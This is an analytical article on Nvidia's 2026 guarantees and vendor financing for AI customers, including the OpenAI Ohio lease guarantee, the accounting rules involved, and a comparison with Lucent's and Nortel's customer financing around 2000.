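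In a hypothetical example, OpenAI fails five years into the lease on one data centre, when the guaranteed value is $10 billion. The exact formula is secret, so this example assumes that Nvidia pays the difference between the guaranteed value and the sale price. Nvidia would owe $3 billion if a buyer paid $7 billion, and $8 billion if the best offer were $2 billion.

Nvidia could take over the lease instead. If the rent is $1 billion a year and Nvidia can sublet the building for $700 million, it loses $300 million a year for the remaining 15 years. At 5% interest, roughly what Nvidia pays on its ten-year bonds, the present value of that loss is $3.1 billion, about the same as the cost of the $7 billion sale. Taking over the lease would be the better choice if Nvidia expected rents to recover or needed the space itself, but if rents fell further, the lease would cost it more than the sale.

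OpenAI would probably default on every phase at once, since the same parent backs them all. SB Energy would then have to find new tenants for more than four gigawatts, perhaps while neoclouds were also losing customers. The exclusivity clause would make this harder, because Google, for example, would probably want to install its own chips. Nvidia could waive the clause, and would have good reason to if it otherwise had to pay billions of dollars.

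A site with a large power connection should be easier to reuse than five-year-old chips, so Nvidia would probably recover a good part of the guaranteed value. OpenAI has also agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses. But if OpenAI went bankrupt and its creditors recovered 20 cents on the dollar, a $3 billion payment under the guarantee would still cost Nvidia $2.4 billion. Nvidia would probably also lose its $30 billion investment in OpenAI.

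### The cap and the expected revenue

Kress expected each generation of equipment at the site to include about 1.5 million chips and to bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion, according to Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. This fits her general figure of $40 billion a gigawatt, which gives $170 billion for 4.25 gigawatts. At a gross margin of 72%, close to what she forecast for the year to January 2028, one generation would earn Nvidia a gross profit of $108 billion to $144 billion, which is more than the $105 billion cap.

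The expected cost of the guarantee is much lower than the cap. Suppose OpenAI has a 4% chance of defaulting in the year when Nvidia's exposure peaks at $98 billion, and a default would cost Nvidia 40% of that amount. Nvidia's expected loss for the year would be 0.04 × 0.4 × $98 billion, or about $1.6 billion.

The comparison with revenue still makes the deal look somewhat better than it is. The guarantee does not pay for any chips, so someone has to provide up to $200 billion for them. If one of the six platforms does, and Nvidia supports the chips' residual value, a default by OpenAI could lead to claims on both the guarantee and the residual-value support. OpenAI would have bought many of Nvidia's chips for other sites anyway, so only profit from the additional sales should count as a return on the guarantee.

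That extra profit may be larger than it would be in 2026, because the Ohio data centres should open after January 2028, when Nvidia's supply shortage may have eased and OpenAI might otherwise choose Broadcom's chips.

If OpenAI replaced the equipment twice during its leases, the three generations would bring Nvidia $450 billion to $600 billion. But the OpenAI commitments that Kress described on Nvidia's August call run only to 2030, and the exclusivity clause does not oblige OpenAI to upgrade. If OpenAI failed early, Nvidia would lose the later sales and have to pay under the guarantee.

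### Nvidia's commitments in August 2026

The Ohio deal raised Nvidia's maximum gross exposure on guarantees from $3.5 billion to $108.5 billion. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* used a much larger total. It matches the sum of all the commitments and guarantees in Nvidia's quarterly report, but only a fifth of it consists of guarantees:

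| Commitment | Amount | When Nvidia has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Components and manufacturing capacity | $279 billion | As suppliers deliver, though it can change some orders |
| Guarantees, including Ohio | $108.5 billion | If a tenant defaults |
| Neoclouds' spare capacity | $36 billion | If no other customer uses it |
| Cloud services for its own research | $29 billion | In any case |
| Data-centre leases for its own use | $25 billion | Once the buildings are ready |
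| Investments in other companies | $25 billion | If certain conditions are met |
| Data-centre leases for others | $20 billion | Until somebody takes them over |
| Its own buildings and equipment | $8 billion | In any case |
| Total | $530.5 billion | |

Nvidia expects to sell products made from the components. If the components cost 28% of what customers pay, $279 billion of them would support about $1 trillion of sales. But they would also cause large losses if demand fell. In early 2025 Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when new American export rules left it with too many of the H20 chips it had designed for China. If Nvidia had to pay on the Ohio guarantee, it would get no product to sell, although it might recover some of the money.

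Nvidia will also never owe the whole $530 billion at once. It is due to pay $267 billion of the $279 billion for supplies by January 2029, and the first Ohio guarantee will take effect only in the year before that date. By the time all nine guarantees are in force, Nvidia will have paid for nearly all of these supplies, though it will no doubt have ordered more.

*NVIDIA's $108b Quarter* (Tunguz, 2026) includes $101 billion of shares that Nvidia already owned in its $581 billion total. Those shares can lose value, but Nvidia has already paid for them.

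The $108.5 billion probably leaves out some support that Nvidia was planning. Kress said on the August call that Nvidia would provide "selective credit enhancement" for nearly 2 gigawatts of compute at another leading AI lab. She did not name the lab or give an amount. At the same amount per gigawatt as in Ohio, the maximum would be almost $50 billion, but the support could take a different form.

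### Slower payment by customers

Nvidia's customers were also taking longer to pay. Days sales outstanding, an estimate of the time between a sale and the payment for it, rose from 45 days to 60 in the quarter to July. It had stayed between 43 and 46 days for the previous eight quarters, according to Tunguz. At the old pace, customers would have owed Nvidia about $48 billion at the end of July instead of $63 billion. The extra $15 billion is in effect a short-term loan to them from Nvidia.

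The delay had a large effect on cash. Nvidia's operations brought in $24.1 billion in the quarter, down from $50.3 billion in the quarter before (Nvidia, 2026), even though revenue and net profit both rose.

Tunguz took the slower payment as an early sign that Nvidia was lending more to customers with weak finances. Nvidia attributed it to the longer terms it had given investment-grade customers. Five direct customers owed 70% of the total, but some of them may be server makers that sell to neoclouds, so the figure doesn't show who ultimately benefited from the longer terms. Still, if Nvidia's explanation is right, the slower payment is poor evidence that neoclouds were struggling to pay.

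Longer payment terms are a form of vendor financing even for a strong customer. At 5% interest, paying for a $10 billion order eleven months later saves the customer about $460 million. American accounting rules let a seller ignore this interest if it expects payment within a year, and Nvidia gives customers at most a year to pay. Nvidia can therefore record the full price as revenue when it delivers the equipment.

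### Accounting for a guarantee

Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantee in August, so its July balance sheet includes no liability for it. Any liability it records later will probably be far below $105 billion. American accounting rules generally require a guarantor to record the guarantee's fair value at the start, which is roughly what an independent company would charge to take on the same risk. If a $10 billion guarantee has a fair value of $300 million, the guarantor records a $300 million liability and discloses the $10 billion in the notes to its accounts. The guarantor must also record the credit losses it expects, and increase that amount if the tenant's finances get worse.

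Some guarantees count as derivatives, which a company revalues every quarter. Nvidia treats its neocloud lease guarantees this way and judged their fair value "not significant". It did not disclose whether it would treat the Ohio guarantee the same way. The choice could affect its reported profit. If the guarantee were a derivative and investors became nervous about OpenAI, Nvidia would have to record a loss straight away, even if OpenAI was still paying its rent.

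The more lenient rule for residual-value guarantees, which Meta can use at Hyperion, applies only to tenants, so Nvidia cannot use it in Ohio. If Nvidia took over the lease in the earlier example, it would become the tenant and have to record a liability of about $10.4 billion, the present value of 15 years' rent.

### Accounting for a sale with residual-value support

The accounting for the six platforms depends on what Nvidia promises. Suppose it sells $10 billion of equipment to an SPV and promises to pay the difference if the equipment is worth less than $4 billion after three years. The SPV keeps the equipment either way, so this generally counts as a sale. If the promise has a fair value of $500 million, Nvidia immediately records $9.5 billion of revenue and a $500 million liability.

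Suppose instead that Nvidia lets the SPV sell the equipment back to it for $4 billion after three years, when both sides expect it to be worth less than that. Because the SPV will almost certainly sell, the deal counts as a lease, and Nvidia would keep the equipment on its balance sheet. If the deal qualified as an operating lease, the usual treatment for a short rental, Nvidia would spread the other $6 billion over the three years. The table compares the two deals, in billions of dollars, if the equipment is worth $3 billion at the end of that period.

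| | Nvidia pays the shortfall | Nvidia buys the equipment back |
|---|---|---|
| Cash received at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Revenue in the first year | 9.5 | 2 |
| Loss on the promise after three years | 1 | 1 |

Nvidia takes the same risk in both deals but reports almost five times as much first-year revenue in one of them. If its support for the platforms consists only of paying shortfalls, it can probably record nearly all of each sale immediately. Investors will then have to check the notes to the accounts to see how much of the risk it has kept.

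Nvidia also has to avoid controlling the SPV. A company must include an SPV in its own accounts if it directs the activities that matter most to the SPV's results and could also take a significant share of its losses or gains. Nvidia would then be selling to itself and could not report the sale as revenue. Nvidia has applied this test to the infrastructure funds it invests in and concluded that it did not have to include them. It put the most it could lose on them at $4.7 billion. Residual-value support would expose Nvidia to some of an SPV's losses, so it has an accounting reason, as well as a commercial one, to leave the decisions to the six firms.

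## Is the financing circular?

Nvidia can report a sale as revenue even when its own investment or guarantee helped the customer pay. Critics call this circular financing, because the seller's money or credit comes back to it as sales. Fortune (2026) reported that many people saw the deals as creating "dangerous interdependencies". Kress acknowledged the criticism on Nvidia's August call but said, "We see it differently."

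The phrase covers three separate accusations, and the answers depend on the kind of support:

| | Shares in customers | Guarantees | August platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Nvidia's money return as revenue? | Some of it | Only if Nvidia has to pay | Very little |
| Does the support create sales? | Probably some | Yes, for the customers concerned | If cheaper credit changes what customers buy |
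| Would Nvidia bear losses? | Up to the whole investment | Up to $118 billion | Up to 25%, in some deals |

### Nvidia's money coming back as revenue

Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion in an AI lab, which spends all of it on Nvidia equipment. Nvidia records $1 billion of revenue and, at a gross margin of 75%, $750 million of gross profit. But its cash has fallen by $250 million, because it got back the $1 billion it invested and spent $250 million making the equipment. It has in effect swapped equipment that cost $250 million for shares priced at $1 billion. That may be a good trade, but the sale doesn't show that anyone else would have paid for the equipment.

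Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Kress estimates that 70% of AI venture funding in general is spent on compute. If the companies Nvidia invested in spent that share of its money on compute, and bought only from Nvidia, about $41 billion would have returned to Nvidia. That is about 15% of its data-centre sales over those months, which were roughly $270 billion.

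The real share is probably much lower. Some of the investment went to infrastructure financiers and other companies that may buy few chips. Vivek Arya of Bank of America also pointed out on the August call that OpenAI and Anthropic are designing their own chips. Nvidia's money can therefore fund a competing product. Huang answered that he expected both labs to use Nvidia compute for a long time. Axios' *Nvidia projects 70% revenue growth in 2028* quotes him as saying his only regret was that he "didn't invest more and sooner".

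A guarantee costs Nvidia no cash as long as the customer keeps paying. If a neocloud's machines sit idle and Nvidia pays for them, the neocloud uses that money to repay the loan it took out to buy them, so Nvidia has paid for its own earlier sale. Nvidia also rents chips from companies it sells to. This is the most direct form of circular financing, although Nvidia needs much of that capacity for its own research.

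The August platforms largely avoid the problem. Huang said all the money would come from third parties, and Nvidia's blog post describes the initiative as "designed to address that concern". If an insurer provides the debt and an outside fund provides the equity, none of Nvidia's own money comes back to it. There may be small exceptions, like the South Korean deal in which Nvidia put up a tenth of the $10 billion.

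Nvidia's investments can also raise its profit without adding to its revenue. It recorded $7.77 billion of net gains on shares in the quarter to July, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*, and $1.8 billion in the next quarter. If Nvidia guarantees a lab's data centre and investors then value the lab more highly, Nvidia may report a gain on its shares in that lab that comes partly from its own guarantee.

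### Sales that depend on Nvidia's credit

Kress justifies supporting the labs by saying they want more compute than they can finance. The support clearly creates sales to those labs, but it may not raise Nvidia's total sales. In August, customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue would double in the year to January 2028, but its supply allowed growth of only about 70%. Turning a lab away would therefore mainly change who got the chips.

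The forecasts presumably include demand from the labs that Nvidia supports, which weakens this defence. Kress expected those labs to provide roughly a quarter of the following year's business. Suppose Nvidia sells $100 of equipment this year. Next year it can supply $170, and customers want $200. The supported labs buy a quarter of the $170, or about $43. If they could buy nothing without Nvidia's help, removing that help would reduce total demand to $157. The shortage would disappear, and Nvidia would sell 7% less than it could make.

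Kress has since raised the growth forecast to roughly 75%, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). If demand has not changed, the same calculation gives 11%.

Both figures are probably too high, because the labs would buy many chips without help. Kress said one of them had already secured "substantial" Nvidia capacity on its own credit. A lab that cannot borrow can rent from a hyperscaler, which then buys the chips. Still, Nvidia's own support may be partly responsible for the shortage it cites as evidence of real demand.

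Felix Wang, who described the August plan as a kind of price cut, told Brush and colleagues that it "raises a lot of questions on what we consider to be real demand". A customer who buys because of a discount is still a real customer. But Nvidia decides how long its own discounts last, whereas lenders can withdraw cheap credit whenever they get nervous. If the interest rate on a five-year loan rose from 7% to 12%, the customer's payments would rise as much as they would with a 14% increase in the equipment's price. A customer that cannot borrow at all might be unable to buy at any price.

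Cheap credit can also bring purchases forward. A neocloud that would have bought half its chips in 2027 and half in 2029 may buy them all in 2027 if it expects loans to become more expensive. Nvidia's sales are then higher in 2027 and lower in 2029, though the neocloud needs no more chips than before.

Nvidia replies that it makes no loans and that independent lenders judge each deal. This argument is more convincing for the platforms than for the neocloud guarantees, because platform lenders with 25% support can still lose most of their money.

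### What Nvidia gains and risks on a supported sale

Suppose Nvidia sells $10 billion of hardware and promises to cover up to 25% of the price. At a 75% gross margin, it earns $7.5 billion before research, other overheads and tax, and it can lose at most $2.5 billion on the promise. Even if the customer fails immediately and the chips prove worthless, Nvidia keeps $5 billion of that gross profit. Lenders who had put up $8 billion would lose $5.5 billion.

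If Nvidia has equipment it cannot otherwise sell, it can profit from supporting almost any customer. Its offer of 25% is weak evidence that the customer will be able to pay. The lenders' willingness to risk the rest is better evidence if they intend to keep the loan.

The incentive was much weaker during the 2026 shortage, but it will grow when supply catches up with demand. Rents are also likely to fall then, which is when a lender should be most careful about Nvidia's recommendations.

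Nvidia's promises to a single customer can add up to more than its profit on the equipment it sells them. In Ohio, Nvidia's guarantee on the site is about $25 billion a gigawatt. If a platform also financed $40 billion of equipment with 25% support, Nvidia could owe another $10 billion. The $35 billion total would exceed Nvidia's gross profit on that equipment, which would be $29 billion at the 72% margin it expects. Nvidia would probably recover much of the site's value, but in the worst case it would need sales of later equipment to come out ahead.

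### Who would bear the losses

James Kisner of Water Tower Research told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed" to a fall in AI spending, through its sales and its shares in AI companies. Nvidia's guarantees had reached $118 billion by the end of October, although its commitments to neoclouds had fallen from $36 billion to $32 billion.

Kress said the risk was limited because Nvidia could redeploy the compute to other customers, and that its investment in AI labs was a small fraction of the free cash flow it expected over the same period. In a general slump, few other customers would want the compute, and Nvidia's cash flow would fall too.

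Lost sales would probably cost Nvidia more than its support for customers. At a 75% margin, a 40% drop from the October quarter's revenue would reduce its gross profit by about $139 billion a year. If the $99 billion of shares it held in July lost half their value, the one-time loss would be about $50 billion. Nvidia would owe the $32 billion for neocloud capacity over several years. It would lose the sales even if it had never invested in a customer, though some of them might not have existed without its help.

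Nvidia would also have to pay for components it no longer needed. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) put the company's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

### Lucent and Nortel, 1998 to 2002

Equipment makers had supported their customers on a large scale once before. In the late 1990s, many new companies built phone and internet networks and bought much of their equipment from the American company Lucent and its Canadian rival Nortel. The new companies had few subscribers and needed to borrow heavily before they could earn anything.

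Lucent offered customers loans and guarantees, often as a condition of winning their orders. Its commitments reached $8.1 billion in September 2000, equal to 28% of that year's revenue, according to Lucent Technologies' *Annual Report 2002*. Nortel had $5.2 billion of loans and promised loans at the end of 2000. Nortel Networks' *Form 10-K* for 2001 attributed them to competition for business.

eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* names some of the borrowers. Lucent gave Leap Wireless, a young mobile phone company, a credit line of $1.35 billion. It also had to give another, TeleCorp PCS, more time under a $425 million deal. Nortel extended $150 million to NETtel, which went bankrupt in October 2000. Two months later, the best offer for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million.

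The market turned in 2001. The table gives Lucent's results for years ending in September, with dollar amounts in billions.

| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 28.9 | 21.3 | 12.3 |
| Gross margin | 41% | 10% | 13% |
| Customer financing commitments at year end | 8.1 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Provisions for bad debts and customer financing | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Cash from operations | −0.7 | −3.4 | −0.8 |

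Lucent recovered little from the customers that failed, including the American network operator Winstar and the Australian phone company One.Tel. By September 2002, it had set aside $950 million against the $1.1 billion that customers had drawn and not repaid. At the end of that year, Nortel had set aside $824 million against $1.12 billion of customer loans, according to Nortel Networks' *Form 10-K* for 2003.

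Outside investors were involved too. In September 2000 Lucent and another party set up a trust to buy some of Lucent's customer loans. A Lucent insurance subsidiary insured the trust against defaults, and an outside insurer agreed to cover losses above $90 million. Lucent could not sell the trust any more loans after Lucent's credit rating fell in February 2001. By September 2002 the trust held about $350 million in loans to five borrowers, all of whom were in default. Lucent expected the outside insurer to bear $298 million of the loss.

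Nortel regularly passed its customer loans to outside lenders in 1999 and 2000, but many of those lenders stopped taking new ones in 2001, so Nortel had to support more of its customers itself just as they were failing. Independent lenders had reviewed and approved the earlier loans, so the six firms' approval of Nvidia's customers would not be enough to show that the demand will last.

The loans had clearly helped Lucent's sales. Revenue fell 26% in the last three months of 2000, and Deborah Hopkins, Lucent's chief financial officer, listed "a more selective vendor financing" programme among several causes, according to InternetNews. ITBusiness.ca reported that some people blamed Nortel's financing deals for leaving customers with stockpiles of unused equipment.

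The SEC, the American securities regulator, alleged in a complaint that Lucent's staff also granted customers improper or undisclosed side agreements and credits in at least ten transactions in fiscal 2000, and that Lucent recorded the revenue wrongly. Nvidia, by contrast, publishes the maximum it could owe on its guarantees.

But the loans to weak customers explain only part of Lucent's collapse. In its annual report, Lucent attributed the fall in revenue mostly to spending cuts by large, established phone companies, and less to customers' financial trouble. The loans and guarantees that customers had drawn by September 2001 came to $3.0 billion, about 4% of Lucent's sales from 1998 to 2000. This excludes loans that customers had already repaid or Lucent had sold, but it suggests that Lucent's credit directly paid for a fairly small part of its sales.

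Customer financing also accounted for a small part of Lucent's losses. The company took about $2.6 billion of charges for it in 2001 and 2002, while its total losses from continuing operations were $26 billion. New phone companies may have had a larger indirect effect, since established ones spent more on their own networks to compete with them. Hyperscalers could likewise be buying chips partly to keep up with labs that depend on Nvidia's support.

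### Nvidia compared with Lucent and Nortel

The next table uses Lucent's figures for its 2000 financial year wherever it gives numbers.

| | Lucent and Nortel | Nvidia in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who lends | The sellers, or lenders that took over their loans | Mostly outside lenders, some with Nvidia's guarantee |
| Credit support as a share of a year's revenue | 28% | 32% |
| Profit needed to cover the support | Nearly six years' worth | About seven months' worth |
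| Gross margin | 41% | 75% |
| Cash from operations | −$0.7 billion in a year | $74.4 billion in six months |
| Average time to collect payment | 114 days | 60 days in July |
| Use of capacity | Too much by 2001 | Full in August, by Nvidia's account |
| Life of the equipment | Decades for cables, less for electronics | About six years so far |

Nvidia's credit support, counting its guarantees and neocloud commitments, is about as large relative to its sales as Lucent's was. The Nvidia figure estimates annual sales as four times October-quarter revenue and includes the Ohio guarantee, which will not begin to take effect until 2028, when revenue may be much higher.

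The largest difference between Nvidia and Lucent is their profit margins. When Lucent lent a customer the full price of $10 billion of equipment, it stood to earn about $4 billion if the customer repaid the loan, or lose the $6 billion the equipment had cost if the customer didn't. It needed at least a 60% chance of repayment to break even. When Nvidia supports 25% of the price, it makes money on the sale even if the customer never pays.

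Lucent itself was also short of money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing*, it had to arrange that financing in early 2001, and analysts hoped it would help Lucent avoid a junk credit rating. Nvidia could absorb losses on its guarantees that were as large as Lucent's relative to sales without needing a rescue. But its profits would protect its customers' lenders only up to the amount it had promised to pay.

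High use of capacity is more reassuring than anything the telecoms companies could show after the crash, but Lucent's sales looked healthy until late in the boom. Its revenue rose 7% in the year to September 2000, and its inventories grew because it built more equipment for expected orders. Nvidia has likewise made very large commitments to suppliers based on what customers say they will need.

The short life of AI chips is bad for lenders, but it should also end a glut of chips sooner than a glut of cables, because owners have to replace their chips within a few years to keep offering the same service. Nvidia's sales might therefore recover faster than Lucent's did, even if the lenders' losses were worse.

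### How to recognise real demand

The most important question for a lender is whether the people and businesses that use AI pay enough to cover its cost. A lab might spend $10 billion a year on compute, with $7 billion coming from users and $3 billion from investors. If the investors stopped, the lab could afford at most $7 billion, and less once it had paid its staff. The other $3 billion of demand is real as long as the investment continues, but a lender can't rely on it lasting through a five-year loan.

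On the August call, Kress said that Nvidia's compute was fully used in every cloud it serves, that cloud companies had more than $2 trillion of unfilled orders, and that venture funding was growing rapidly. Full use shows that Nvidia's customers are not storing idle machines, but a start-up can keep its chips busy while paying for them with investors' money. Some of the cloud companies' orders are contracts with AI labs, so they depend on the finances of the same customers that Nvidia is helping.

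The venture funding reflects investors' enthusiasm rather than users' spending. AI companies raised $400 billion in the first half of 2026, and if they spend 70% of it on compute, that is $280 billion. Nvidia's data-centre sales in the six months to July were about $164 billion. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the companies may spend the money over several years and much of it will pay for rent and electricity. But they suggest that investors are paying for a large part of the compute that labs and start-ups use.

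Comparing sales with installations can show whether customers are stockpiling equipment, as Nortel's reportedly did. Nvidia expected neoclouds to add capacity in 2026 that would require about $125 billion of equipment. Its sales outside the hyperscalers were about $120 billion in the nine months to October. The two figures are reasonably consistent, since some of those sales went to businesses and governments and equipment takes time to install. There is no sign of a large stockpile, but the figures are too rough to rule out a few months' worth.

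A change in Nvidia's terms is more informative because it shows what customers do with less help from Nvidia. Tunguz writes that Nvidia tightened its financing in the quarter to October and links this to the smaller share of sales outside the hyperscalers. Those sales still grew 18% from the previous quarter, while sales to hyperscalers grew 23%. Lucent's revenue fell when it became more selective about financing. The comparison favours Nvidia, although many of the chips Nvidia delivered that quarter were probably for projects that already had financing.

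The interest rates that unsupported customers will pay are also useful evidence. Small neoclouds were borrowing at about 12% in the summer of 2026, so they must have expected to rent out the chips at a good profit even at that rate. Some may have been too optimistic, but their lenders provided the money without a promise from a strong company.

The most convincing evidence that the financing isn't circular would be customers that no longer needed Nvidia's financial support. If a neocloud replaced a guaranteed loan with an unguaranteed one at a similar rate, its lenders would be relying on its own customers and equipment for repayment. OpenAI could provide a much larger example in Ohio, where Nvidia's guarantee ends early if OpenAI's credit rating becomes strong enough.

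## September to December 2026: falling share prices and tighter terms

Four months after the August announcement, it was still unclear whether any of the six memorandums had become a final agreement, or whether any of the firms had arranged a loan under one. Bloomberg's source had expected the first deals within months. Meanwhile, AI shares fell, and lenders became more reluctant to lend unless a strong company backed the borrower.

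### The platforms by 5 December

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, sorted the year's AI hardware financings into closed and pending deals. It put the $500 billion plan between the two groups because company filings did not show which one it belonged in.

SpaceX has agreed to lease up to $51.3 billion of AI chips, and four of the six firms belong to the group behind the lease. It is unclear whether this deal counts towards the $500 billion. Executives indicated in August that deals already under way would count, and if this one does, the platforms have reached about a tenth of their target. But the firms could have done the deal without any memorandum, as Apollo did when it lent against the chips that the Valor fund leases to xAI.

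Even if the lease counts, it is weak evidence that the platforms can work for the labs and neoclouds Nvidia designed them for, because those companies cannot offer lenders as much as SpaceX does. SpaceX backs the lease with its own credit and puts in 15% of the money first, which would be $7.7 billion if the 15% applies to the full amount. It can also pay the rent from its rocket and satellite business.

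A signed final agreement would be clearer proof of progress, as would a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that one of the firms named as part of its platform. Nvidia's accounts could also provide proof, because if Nvidia supported 25% of a $10 billion deal, it would probably have to disclose that it could owe $2.5 billion.

### The fall in AI shares

On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. A figure of about $70 billion had circulated a few weeks earlier. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% on 8 October, Oracle's 6%, Broadcom's 5% and Nvidia's 3%, according to CNBC prices collected by Cape Fear Advisors.

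Investors had adjusted OpenAI's revenue figure upwards to compare it with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies and OpenAI does not. The $20 billion correction did not mean that OpenAI's customers had started paying less. Shares fell across the businesses that supply OpenAI after the correction, but they may have had other reasons to fall, and none of the companies mentioned OpenAI in their filings on that day or the next.

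The wider market fell much further in November. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November and ended the day about 12% below its October record. Reuters attributed the drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. The main index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. After another fall on 4 December, the Nasdaq was slightly lower than on 5 November.

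Nvidia's results on 17 November temporarily lifted its shares, which rose more than 4% in late trading, according to Wheatley's *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (2026). Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January, 12% more than in the previous quarter. But the new quarter has an extra week, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), so revenue per week would grow by only about 4%. That need not mean weaker demand, since Nvidia could not make enough chips to fill its orders.

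Falling share prices matter to lenders because neoclouds sell new shares to raise their part of the cost. Suppose a neocloud worth $40 billion needs $2 billion of equity to buy $10 billion of equipment. The new investors get just under 5% of the company. If the neocloud's value halves before the sale, they get about 9%. The existing owners may buy fewer chips, or try to borrow a larger part of the price, which would leave lenders with less protection.

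### OpenAI's and Anthropic's finances

OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, Fortune reported, although the company described itself as growing rapidly. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web.

Two flat months are too few to show that OpenAI has stopped growing, but its plans depend on growth. The first 4.25 gigawatts of its Ohio campus would need about $170 billion of Nvidia equipment. If OpenAI leased that equipment on the terms in the worked example, where the yearly rent was 22% of the price, it would pay $37 billion a year. That is about three-quarters of its annualised revenue in November, and it would also have to pay for buildings, electricity and staff. The campus will open in phases from 2028, so OpenAI has some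 time to increase its revenue, but a lender deciding in 2026 has to guess how much it will grow.

Anthropic's finances looked stronger in some ways. Fortune, citing a securities filing, reported that its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, though quarterly growth had slowed from about 144% to 47%. Most of the company's $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that investors can exchange for shares. Anthropic blamed its operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue, mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing capacity.

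The filing also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or 13 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Assuming the payments were spread evenly over ten years, they would be about $90 billion a year, which Anthropic could not afford at its current size. Another quarter of 47% growth would raise its annualized revenue to $100 billion, enough to cover the payments but leave little for anything else. If it kept growing at that pace, Anthropic could afford its commitments fairly soon.

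Lenders were particularly interested in this because about four-fifths of the large chip financings announced in 2026 were for equipment that Anthropic would rent.

Some of the companies that are to supply the labs with capacity have very little income of their own. Cape Fear Advisors compared the labs' largest commitments with the suppliers' annual revenue. The commitments were 9.9 times annual revenue at Oracle, 2,057 times at SB Energy and 3,133 times at the neocloud Nscale. SB Energy and Nscale are only starting to build, so their ratios should drop quickly. Until then, if a lab stopped paying, neither company could repay its lenders from other business.

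Nvidia also depends on the labs more each year. Kress estimated in November that the leading labs would provide about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes. In August she had expected the labs that Nvidia supports to account for roughly a quarter of its business the following year. If the two estimates cover the same companies, and total sales grow 75% as Nvidia forecasts, the labs' purchases would rise from $15 to $44 for every $100 of Nvidia's first-year sales, providing nearly 40% of its growth.

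### Interest rates and short loans

The deals that closed in 2026 had very different interest rates, depending on who would pay if the equipment earned too little. The table uses Cape Fear Advisors' figures.

| Deal | What lenders rely on | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan | Meta's contract | 7% |
| SpaceX's lease of up to $51.3 billion | SpaceX's credit and its 15% contribution | 8.28% |
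| Fermi's loans for turbines and other equipment | The equipment | 12.3% to 16.9% |

CoreWeave's 7% is higher than the fixed rate of about 5.9% in March, perhaps because it includes fees. Fermi, which is developing a data-centre campus, borrowed mainly against power equipment, which should keep its value longer than chips. It still paid about twice as much as SpaceX at the top of its range.

The deals differ too much for these rates to prove that borrowing became more expensive during the autumn. The closest comparison is between SpaceX's new lease and the debt behind its second Valor lease, which cost 7.375% in February. Both depend on SpaceX's credit, and the later rate is about 0.9 percentage points higher. On the $43.6 billion left after a 15% contribution, the difference would add nearly $400 million a year. But the new deal is far larger, and a lease rate may include some profit for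 the chips' owners.

Lenders also asked borrowers to put in more of their own money. CoreWeave's August loan, the one that outlasts its customers' contracts, covers 70% of the cost of the chips. The full $2.6 billion would buy about $3.7 billion of chips, with CoreWeave paying the other $1.1 billion. CoreWeave also guarantees this loan, whereas the Meta-backed loan is non-recourse, with some exceptions.

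Some companies could borrow only for short periods. In October the neocloud Nebius took a 364-day bridge loan from Citi, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). A bridge loan covers a borrower until it can raise longer-term money, often by selling bonds. Nebius would have turned to the market for high-yield bonds, which are rated below investment grade, but that market was on hold until after the midterm elections. The data-centre company Core Scientific had also drawn $925 million of a one-year bridge loan, which its parent company guaranteed.

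A company can default on a bridge loan even if all its customers pay. Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion for a year to buy chips that bring in $250 million a year after running costs. When the loan is due, the neocloud has at most $250 million and must find a new lender for the other $750 million. It can probably afford a higher interest rate, since a five-year loan of $750 million costs about $15 million a year more at 12% than at 9%. But if nobody will lend to it at all, it defaults.

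### Projects still waiting for money

Several other projects had customers or plans but not all of their funding. The first four rows come from Cape Fear Advisors, and the last comes from *ChronoScale's $7.5B Odessa deal* (Sean, 2026).

| Project | What was missing |
|---|---|
| SB Energy's power plants for the Ohio campus | A signed government funding agreement |
| A $3.1 billion loan to ZanKore | Final terms of a contract for Nvidia to buy unsold capacity |
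| Nvidia's $1 billion for Nscale | Confirmation of a payment due around 16 November |
| Fermi's Project Matador | A binding agreement to replace a letter of intent |
| ChronoScale's data centre in Odessa, Texas | A loan for the chips |

ChronoScale seems to have most of what a lender would want. It is due to run 65 megawatts of chips with a partner, STN, for a leading AI lab that the companies did not name. The deal is worth up to $7.5 billion over six years, and the power supply is firm. If the whole sum is rent, the lab would pay about $19 million a megawatt each year, slightly more than other neoclouds were getting on long contracts.

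The chips alone would cost between $1.6 billion and $2.6 billion at Nvidia's prices, and in mid-November the loan to buy them had not closed. ChronoScale has to fund the gap until it does, so a small company is carrying a risk it presumably hoped to pass to lenders quickly. Loans often close some time after a customer signs, so the delay is not a sign of failure.

Two of the other projects were waiting for Nvidia. ZanKore's lenders apparently want Nvidia's promise to pay for unused machines before they commit, so a delay at Nvidia could hold up the whole $3.1 billion.

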